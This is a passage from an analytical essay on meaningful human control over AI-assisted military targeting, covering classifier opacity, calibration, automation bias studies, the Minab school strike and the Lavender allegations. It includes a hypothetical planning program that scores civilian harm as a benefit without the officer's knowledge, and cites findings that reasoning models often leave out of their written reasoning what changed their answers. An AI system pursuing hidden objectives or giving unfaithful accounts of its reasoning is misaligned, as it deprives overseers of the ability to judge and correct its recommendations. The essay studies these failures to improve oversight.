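3. What has changed since the data were gathered?
4. How does the system fail in this setting?
5. What alternatives exist, including another weapon, a later strike, a second look or no strike?

The third question is separate because a correct answer to either of the first two can go out of date. The fourth refers to "this setting" because, as Moyes points out, predictability depends on how a technology interacts with its surroundings. A classifier's results in an open desert may be a poor guide to how it will perform among barns and orchards.

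The definitions offer less support for the fifth question. Sharkey's level 2 gives the person several targets to choose from, but not several ways to deal with one of them. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, comes closer when he writes that a general must compare an autonomous weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that people operate before deploying it. The rest of the question comes from the duty of precautions, since nobody can choose the least harmful option without knowing the options.

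The operator does not have to find all the answers alone. Moyes accepts that many people and machines will produce the information, but insists that at some point it must come together for someone to make an informed judgement. That person also needs the time and authority to refuse, which the checklist does not measure.

### The same strike with two operators

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a rocket launcher under a net beside a farmhouse at noon. At 12:20 the launcher drives away, and a farmer parks a truck under the same net. At 12:40 the software labels a new image "launcher, 84%" because it has learned to associate nets with launchers.

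The first operator is in the loop and sees the new label beside the noon photograph, which clearly shows the launch tubes. Intelligence staff expect the launcher to fire that evening. They report two adults in the farmhouse and offer a smaller warhead or a delay until the vehicle reaches open ground. The operator has good information about the target as it was at noon, the people nearby and the alternatives. But the photograph isn't marked with a time, and nobody has mentioned the software's problem with nets. After thinking for ten minutes, the operator chooses the smaller warhead and approves the strike, and the missile destroys the farmer's truck.

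The second operator is on the loop. A drone circling above the farm will attack in five minutes unless someone stops it. The operator has the same intelligence report and list of alternatives, and has also seen test results in which the software mistook vehicles under nets for launchers. A live feed from another drone shows the two adults in the yard and, under the edge of the net, a flat bed with no launch tubes. The operator vetoes the attack with three minutes left.

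The first operator made the worse decision despite having the stronger position, and was not careless. If the two operators swapped information, the one in the loop would refuse the strike, and the one on the loop would probably let it happen.

The accounts disagree about these operators. Sharkey would reject both arrangements, which fall at levels 3 and 4 of his scale. Under Article 36's original requirements, the first operator takes the necessary positive action but lacks the necessary information, while the second has the information but never starts the attack on the truck. Horowitz and Scharre might accept the second arrangement, since they think people have meaningful control over supervised defensive weapons that fire without a new command. The first system fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it responds to a net. The second does better because they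 count the operator as part of the system, and the operator responds to what is under the net.

### Too vague or too strict

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement", and proposes assessing each weapon by time, geography and discernment. Article 36 partly concedes the point in *Evaluating human control*, which uses the term as a "placeholder" for the recognition that some human control is necessary. Moyes argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spell out the control they want. That is a fair defence of the term for use in negotiations, but it doesn't help an officer decide whether a particular operator has meaningful control. The checklist is easier to apply, because an inspector could ask the first operator how old the photograph was.

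Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, doubts that Article 36's three requirements add much. She argues that the law already demands the information, that requiring a positive action for each attack gives up the main advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to change how the weapon behaves. She is largely right about the information, though listing it may still help designers build a screen that shows it. Her point about accountability is weaker because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in effect argue, people who expect to answer for a system have a reason to prevent its mistakes.

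Trabucco also asks whether an operator has meaningful control if the decision depends on how the screen presents the data. One operator might approve a target labelled "95 percent enemy" but hesitate if the screen emphasised a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians. This fails the tracking test for control because the decision changes while the facts stay the same.

Others make the opposite complaint, that the standard is too demanding. Horowitz and Scharre used their catapult and sling examples against the 2014 definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing "control" with "command", on the grounds that direct oversight of a system's actions conflicts with the benefits of autonomy. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) keeps both aims but separates them, describing meaningful control as a moral and legal matter and "effective" control as an operational one.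 It warns that attention to performance alone may erode meaningful control.

The comparison with old weapons is a weaker objection than it seems. Someone with a sling usually saw the target a moment before releasing the stone, which landed seconds later, so what they knew had almost no time to go out of date. A drone can still be searching hours after launch, when everything its crew knew then may be out of date, so it is reasonable to ask more of the people who use it.

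Amoroso and Tamburrini develop a similar idea more generally. They reject a single standard for all weapons and argue that the required control should depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels, they would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough for a planned target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, or for an attack in a desert or on the high seas where no civilians are present. A weapon's ability to search for long periods, learn or swarm would be a reason for stricter control. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time were so tight that a person was still clearly choosing the target.

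Armed forces have sometimes wanted more control than a weapon offered. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for its own targets, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

This answers the complaint about old weapons fairly well, since a ship's defensive gun no longer has to meet the same standard as a drone searching for targets near a village. It answers the complaint about vagueness less well, because states would still have to agree on which surroundings are simple enough for an exception. Under the default rule, both arrangements at the farmhouse would be unlawful, including the one in which the operator saved the truck. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reasonably reply that a rule has to cover the many operators who will not have a second drone overhead.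 They also want designers to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and why it suggests a target. Without that information, even an operator who chooses from a list at level 2 may not learn that the software is reacting to a net.

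## Why deep-learning systems may leave the operator without the information to judge an attack

An operator can read "launcher, 84%" on a screen without knowing why the software applied that label. This problem is called opacity, which means that people who rely on a system can see its output but cannot understand the grounds for it. A system can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret, because an engineer could print out every weight in the network and still be unable to say why it labelled a particular truck a launcher.

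Many critics of military AI believe that opacity undermines oversight even when a person must approve each strike. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether an attack is legitimate, a person needs grounds for believing that the target is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
2. A deep-learning system gives the operator a label and a score, but no grounds.
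3. The operator often has no independent source of information about the target.
4. The operator therefore often cannot judge whether the attack is legitimate.

The need for grounds follows fairly directly from the legal duty to verify a target, since a sincere but unsupported belief would not be enough. Whether neural networks provide such grounds, and whether operators have other information to rely on, depends on the system and on how a force uses it.

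### What the network learns

Units in the first layer of an image classifier compute weighted sums of the brightness of neighbouring pixels, and typically respond to edges or patches of colour. Later layers combine those responses into more complicated patterns. Training keeps any combination that reduces the error, whether or not people have a word for it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in one image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An officer who learned that this unit had been active would know very little about the picture. The label also depends on many units at once, so even a unit with a clear meaning explains only a small part of it.

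Some learned features correspond to things people can recognize but are the wrong basis for identifying a target, like the camouflage net in the farmhouse example. A classifier that relies on nets may still get most of its test pictures right, and its output looks the same whether it is responding to a net or to launch tubes.

### Why the score can mislead

The formula divides a total of 100% among the categories that the engineers chose, so the score is not the probability that the label is correct, although it looks like one. If the object under the net is a combine harvester and the network has no such category, the scores for launcher, truck and tractor still add up to 100%.

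The formula also discards information, because only the differences between the raw numbers affect the result. Raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 give "launcher" a score of 84%, and so do −6, −8 and −9. In the second case the network may have found little sign of any of the three vehicles, but the operator would still see 84%.

Engineers call a score calibrated if, among all the pictures that score 84%, about 84% of the labels are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were often overconfident. They corrected this simply by dividing the raw numbers by a constant before calculating the scores. Dividing 4, 2 and 1 by 2, for example, lowers the launcher's score from 84% to 63%. Engineers find the right constant by comparing the scores with how often the labels are right, using pictures whose correct labels they know.

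This correction works while new pictures resemble the old ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) altered the test data by increasing amounts and found that scores became less trustworthy as the changes grew, even after this kind of correction. In war, smoke, snow, damage and enemy concealment constantly change the pictures. In an Air Force Times interview about Ukrainian drones, one person said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

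The same article cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, on how often Maven identified objects correctly. Maven was right about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were right 84% of the time overall. These figures are too old to show how well Maven works now, but they illustrate why an average is a poor guide to a single case. An operator who knew only the 60% figure would have trusted the system far too much in bad weather.

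Networks also make mistakes that no person would make. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. A tired analyst might confuse a truck with a launcher, and a colleague would know to watch for that. An error that doesn't depend on any resemblance a person can see is much harder to anticipate. Anyone who looks at the turtle can correct the mistake at once, so such errors are most dangerous when the operator sees only the label, or an image too poor to check it against.

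### Why most alarms can be false when accuracy is 98%

A more ordinary problem arises when targets are rare. A system might examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and find 95% of the launchers but wrongly flag 2% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as launchers | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

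The system classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98%. But only 95 of its 293 flags, or 32%, are correct. An operator who approved all of them would attack about two harmless vehicles for every launcher. Accuracy is a bad measure here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the vehicles correctly.

The chance that a flag is right is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), where b is the share of launchers among all the vehicles, s is the share of launchers that the system finds, and f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. A system that is right in 98% of its flags at a depot where half the vehicles are launchers would be right in fewer than 5% on roads where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, even though the software, s and f are unchanged. The operator therefore needs intelligence staff to say roughly how common launchers are in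 the area.

The score has the same weakness. If half the vehicles in the training pictures were launchers, a launcher is a little over 5 times as likely as another vehicle to get a calibrated score of 84%. On a road where other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, the chance that the truck with that score is a launcher is only about 5%.

Checking the 293 flagged vehicles with a second system can remove most of the false flags. If the second system has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it will confirm about 90 of the launchers and only 4 of the other vehicles. About 96% of the remaining flags will then be right, but the second system will miss 5 more launchers. If both systems learned from the same pictures and both react to nets, though, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, and their agreement will be very little evidence that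 a flag is right.

A human lookout with the same error rates would also be wrong about two-thirds of the time. But the lookout could give reasons, such as "I saw four tubes" or "it was the right length", and the officer could use them to separate the better reports from the worse ones. A list of 293 labels without reasons gives the officer much less information for doing this.

### What else the operator can consult

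Operators often do have a source of information independent of the software. When Maven puts a yellow box around a vehicle in drone footage, the operator can look at the vehicle. If the operator can clearly see launch tubes, that is a reason to believe the vehicle is a launcher, and it doesn't matter much how the software found it.

The claim is more plausible when a recommendation draws on many kinds of data. According to Klare, in the Iran campaign Maven combined radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, and generated plans of attack that included the direction of approach and the munitions. A person can't check a pattern in thousands of intercepted signals at a glance. If the software suggests a building as a target because of such a pattern, a photograph of the roof may give the operator no information about who is inside.

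Sources may also be less independent than they look. A map, a target file and a recommendation on the screen can all repeat the same database entry. An operator who compares them will find that they agree and may mistake this for confirmation.

The argument from opacity therefore applies to operators who have only the classifier's output, which is usually not enough to judge an attack. Operators can often judge an attack despite an opaque classifier if they also have a live feed, a recent intelligence report and time to ask questions.

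### Maoz's "intention gap"

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, goes further in an April 2026 essay, *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*. He argues that the debate about keeping people in the loop is a distraction from the "intention gap", the difference between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the strike. The overseer may know which target the system recommends without knowing what goal the recommendation serves.

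In a hypothetical case, engineers have trained a planning program to keep enemy launchers out of action for as long as possible. It recommends striking a launcher now, while it is beside a farmhouse, rather than an hour later, when it will be in open country. The officer assumes the reason is the risk of losing track of the vehicle. In fact, the plan scored higher because rubble and ambulances had blocked the road after similar strikes in the training data, which delayed the replacement launcher. The program has in effect counted harm to civilians as a benefit. An officer who knew this would surely reject the plan, but nothing on the screen shows it.

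Maoz wants more research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside networks, and would also use methods from the study of human intention. The main reply supports interpretability but objects to the talk of intentions, because a network is a statistical system that can be tested without deciding whether it "wants" anything. On this view, armed forces should instead measure how each component behaves in the conditions where they will use it, and publish its error rates. One component might estimate civilian harm, and another might only flag out-of-date records. Each would have to do better than the existing human process before it could join the chain. Similarly, a naval officer who authorises a cruise missile needs to know how well it performs and how it fails, but does not need to understand its guidance algorithm.

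The reply is right that testing doesn't need a theory of machine intentions. Testers could give the planning program pairs of plans that differed only in the harm to civilians, and check whether the more harmful plan scored higher. But Maoz's concern is strongest for possibilities that nobody thought to test, and for situations unlike those tested.

Testing for rare errors also takes a lot of data. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials, and testers would need a new set of trials for each setting where the system behaves differently. They can fairly easily collect that many pictures of trucks on open roads, but few armies will have 30,000 pictures of a new enemy vehicle under snow.

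### Can reliability take the place of reasons?

A classifier's test results can be grounds for believing its label, even if nobody can explain how the classifier produced it. Similarly, a bomb-disposal team may trust a dog that has found explosives in hundreds of trials, although nobody can say exactly what the dog smells. When it signals at a bag, its record gives the team good reason to believe that the bag contains explosives.

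This is a good objection about identification, provided that the tests match the place where the system is used and the operator knows how common the targets are, but it covers little else. Even from the most reliable launcher detector, the operator can't learn who is in the farmhouse, what the strike would achieve or whether a smaller warhead would do. The operator has to get those facts from another source before anyone can judge proportionality.

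Another objection is that human reasoning is partly hidden too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. An intelligence analyst who says "I recognised the tubes" may likewise have reacted to something else and unknowingly made up the reason afterwards.

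When an analyst says of a truck, "There are tubes at the left edge of the frame," the officer can check that claim whatever caused the analyst to make it, and can ask what else the object might be. These checks matter more to the officer than a true account of the analyst's mental processes. An explanation is useful in targeting if it leads people to evidence about the target, and this is a sensible standard for software as well.

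### Do explanation tools help?

A common tool for image classifiers is a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the label. In the farmhouse example, a map that highlighted the net but not the vehicle would be a useful warning.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a classifier to make the wolf-and-husky mistake mentioned earlier. They showed its results to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw which parts of the pictures it had used, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

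Other tools have done worse. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised weights in the network to test several methods of producing heat maps. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed. With some methods they hardly did, which suggests that those maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture. An operator might find such a map convincing because it outlines the truck neatly.

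Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the system's confidence.

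Systems built on large language models can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may leave out what determined it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models by adding hints to questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and their percentages may differ.

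Mechanistic interpretability goes further and traces the computation itself. Researchers can now identify many internal features, follow some of the connections between them, and alter the features to see how the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. Their company, Anthropic, said at the time that understanding even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort.

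None of these experiments involved operators choosing targets, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest that explanation tools are more useful to engineers looking for a faulty feature before deployment than to an operator with five minutes to decide. An engineer can try hundreds of pictures and notice that the tool keeps highlighting the net, while an operator sees one picture and may take the highlighted area as proof. A recent, dated photograph would often be more useful to the operator.

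### The school at Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, quickly became a standard example of the dangers of military AI. Later reporting points to a different problem.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths, has collected accounts from survivors and relatives. Staff had started sending the children home because the war had begun, and many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher who was in the yard said the first missile hit at about 11:16 am and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too. Iran's education ministry reported three strikes.

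Casualty figures differ. Airwars, in an assessment updated on October 8, 2026, counts at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and one teacher's unborn child, replacing an earlier Iranian figure of 168. Some American reports used higher numbers, such as "about 180" in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The prosecutor's count includes 73 boys and 47 girls, so the common description of the building as a girls' school is incomplete.

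President Trump said on March 7 that Iran was responsible for the attack on the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. By March 11, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

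The building's civilian use had been visible in satellite images for years. They show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool not connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets. The note therefore never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

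The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. According to The Decoder, US doctrine makes target vetting, the process of checking the intelligence behind a target, optional. It is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

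Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The role of AI is harder to establish. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected the early speculation about AI. But in September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, reported that "overreliance" on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, though its headline is stronger than its text. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official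 reviewed the site. To keep up with the first day's targets, staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

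If these accounts are right, people relied too much on software, but not because they couldn't see inside a neural network. They needed to know whether Maven checked the age of its records, and Palantir could presumably have told them in a sentence. A perfectly transparent system wouldn't have helped much if it used the same database. The operator could have seen and fully understood the explanation that the building was a naval facility, but that information was years out of date. A recent satellite image could have exposed the error, and so might fairly simple software that compared the database with a public map, which some targeting experts now want.

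Minab is therefore weak evidence for the argument from opacity, but it doesn't refute it, since an opaque classifier could still cause a disaster elsewhere. The case suggests that interpretability research, which Maoz puts first, would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The strike also shows how the duty to verify a target can apply when nobody intended to hit a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On September 17, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and concluded that the strike was a war crime and an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the lawyer Gabor Rona (2026) says the mission could have made a more convincing case. The Pentagon holds most of the evidence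 a tribunal would need about who saw the old entry, what warnings they had received and what they could have checked in the time available.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years, KEYT reported. When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

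In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told colleagues the report would stay private until after the November 3 elections. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). On October 20, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out "when the time comes", according to *Хегсет* (2026), an article from Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti. No release had been reported by early December.

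## Whether people check what the machine recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence against it. It includes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some of the staff who prepared the first day's strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. If they took the absence of a flag as a sign that a target was sound, they made an error of omission.

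The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. In the farmhouse example, either tendency could lead an operator to kill the farmer. An operator with automation bias might approve a strike on a "launcher" even though the live feed clearly shows a flat bed with no tubes. One with algorithm aversion might ignore a correct warning that the object is a farm truck, because "the computer is always wrong".

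The same person can make both mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues mention "selective adherence", in which people accept a recommendation only when it confirms what they already believe. An officer who thinks one village shelters the enemy might accept every launcher the software finds there and question the ones it finds elsewhere.

Relying on a machine is often sensible. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even an elite pilot can. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that direct human control is sometimes undesirable. Reliance becomes a bias when people rely on the machine more than its record and the available evidence justify.

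Better machines can make automation bias worse. According to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Workload, rank and blame

Checking takes effort, and people pay less attention to what they are approving as the requests pile up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users may also lose the skill that checking requires. For example, an analyst who no longer searches drone footage unaided will probably get worse at recognising a launcher. This evidence comes mostly from civilian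 work, but targeting cells have no obvious protection against either problem.

Rank adds to the pressure. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that junior staff copy the habits of colleagues they admire, and that lenient checking spreads faster if superiors reward it. They also point out that operators are personally responsible if they override the system and the override goes wrong, but can blame the software if they approve a bad recommendation.

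Suppose an operator suspects that the truck under the net belongs to a farmer. If the operator refuses the strike and a launcher fires from that spot in the evening, everyone will know who refused. If the operator approves the strike and the farmer dies, the operator can point to the label on the screen, "launcher, 84%". So the operator may approve without believing the label. Lessons about the limits of AI wouldn't help much, because the operator already knows them.

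The prospect of blame can also encourage officers to refuse a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. Whether blame makes officers more likely to approve or to refuse probably depends on what their unit treats as normal. If they have to justify every refusal but no approvals, they will tend to approve.

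### What the experiments found

Sharkey describes an early experiment in which the engineer Mary Cummings used an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve a single suggestion, as at level 3 on Sharkey's scale, became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger test, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change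 their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge leads people to trust AI before they can see its limits.

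The differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing. Someone performing at that level has a fairly good reason to listen to an "extensively tested" adviser.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

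| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging automation bias, because it leaves out rounds in which the advice was right. It also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

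The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, about the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. In roughly half of those rounds, the advice should have agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept an answer that was already right may therefore have been counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

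More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the survey described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference.

The largest test with military participants also points away from automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary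 Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, but more detailed information closed the gap. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

To measure how well people check the machine's recommendations, researchers have to compare how often people refuse wrong ones with how often they refuse right ones. A lower approval rate alone does not show good checking, because an officer who refused one AI-generated target in five at random would look averse to algorithms and still approve most of the bad ones.

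Another project put participants through realistic simulations instead of relying on surveys alone. The Australian Army Research Centre published the project's findings, which suggest that people using a decision-support tool may sometimes give its data no weight. The researchers think it is too early to draw conclusions about battlefield decisions.

Overall, the military experiments don't support the common assumption that people in uniform will approve whatever the machine suggests.

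### What a survey leaves out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for finishing it. In war, an operator may review targets for weeks, tired and under orders, with colleagues at risk if a real launcher escapes. The survey had no superior officer, no quota and no one to blame. Critics expect routine approval under the pressures that the survey lacked, so its results are weak evidence of whether it happens in war.

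Two features of the aircraft test probably made automation bias less likely. The AI was right only about half the time, so participants never saw the long run of correct answers that leads people to stop checking. They also gave their own answer before getting the AI's advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. In a targeting cell, the analyst usually does see the AI's decision first, for example as a yellow box already drawn around a truck.

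The test measured only errors of commission. It did not test whether participants would notice something the machine had missed, which people reportedly failed to do at Minab.

The comparison between cadets and the public has weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets all attended an American academy, were mostly male, and were much better at the task from the start. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and think West Point's training may explain the remaining gap in results, but say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey.

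*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Knowing these attitudes helps in designing systems people will accept, but an officer who favours strict oversight in a survey may still approve the fortieth target of the night without opening the file.

### Two shootdowns

During the 2003 war in Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The crews routinely left the system on its automated settings, which made it easier for the mistake to end in a launch. Sharkey blames the short time the crews had to veto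 an attack.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system supplied altitude readings and radio signals, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. The readings were largely right. They showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues probably overstate the system's role when they write that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

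A rule to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. In both cases the crew needed to check their conclusion against separate evidence, such as a list of friendly flights in the area or a second look at the altitude.

These incidents don't show which mistake is more common. People investigate when an aircraft is shot down, but there is usually nothing to investigate when a crew correctly overrules or trusts a machine.

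### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known allegation of routine approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazines +972 and Local Call made the allegation in April 2024, relying on anonymous Israeli sources. According to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, the sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war and that the army treated its output "as if it were a human decision".

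Amoroso and colleagues summarise the most serious claims. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the reports, Lavender also made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

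If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake, although this counts people marked, not people attacked. The check described would have caught very few of those mistakes. It could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that a man it had marked was a civilian. Even a very attentive operator would have had little chance of noticing, because the procedure didn't require any evidence that the man was a fighter.

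A 2023 report in the same magazines described pressure to approve more targets. A source said the targeting division had gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The report also compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues argue that commanders had created the shortage of time themselves by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

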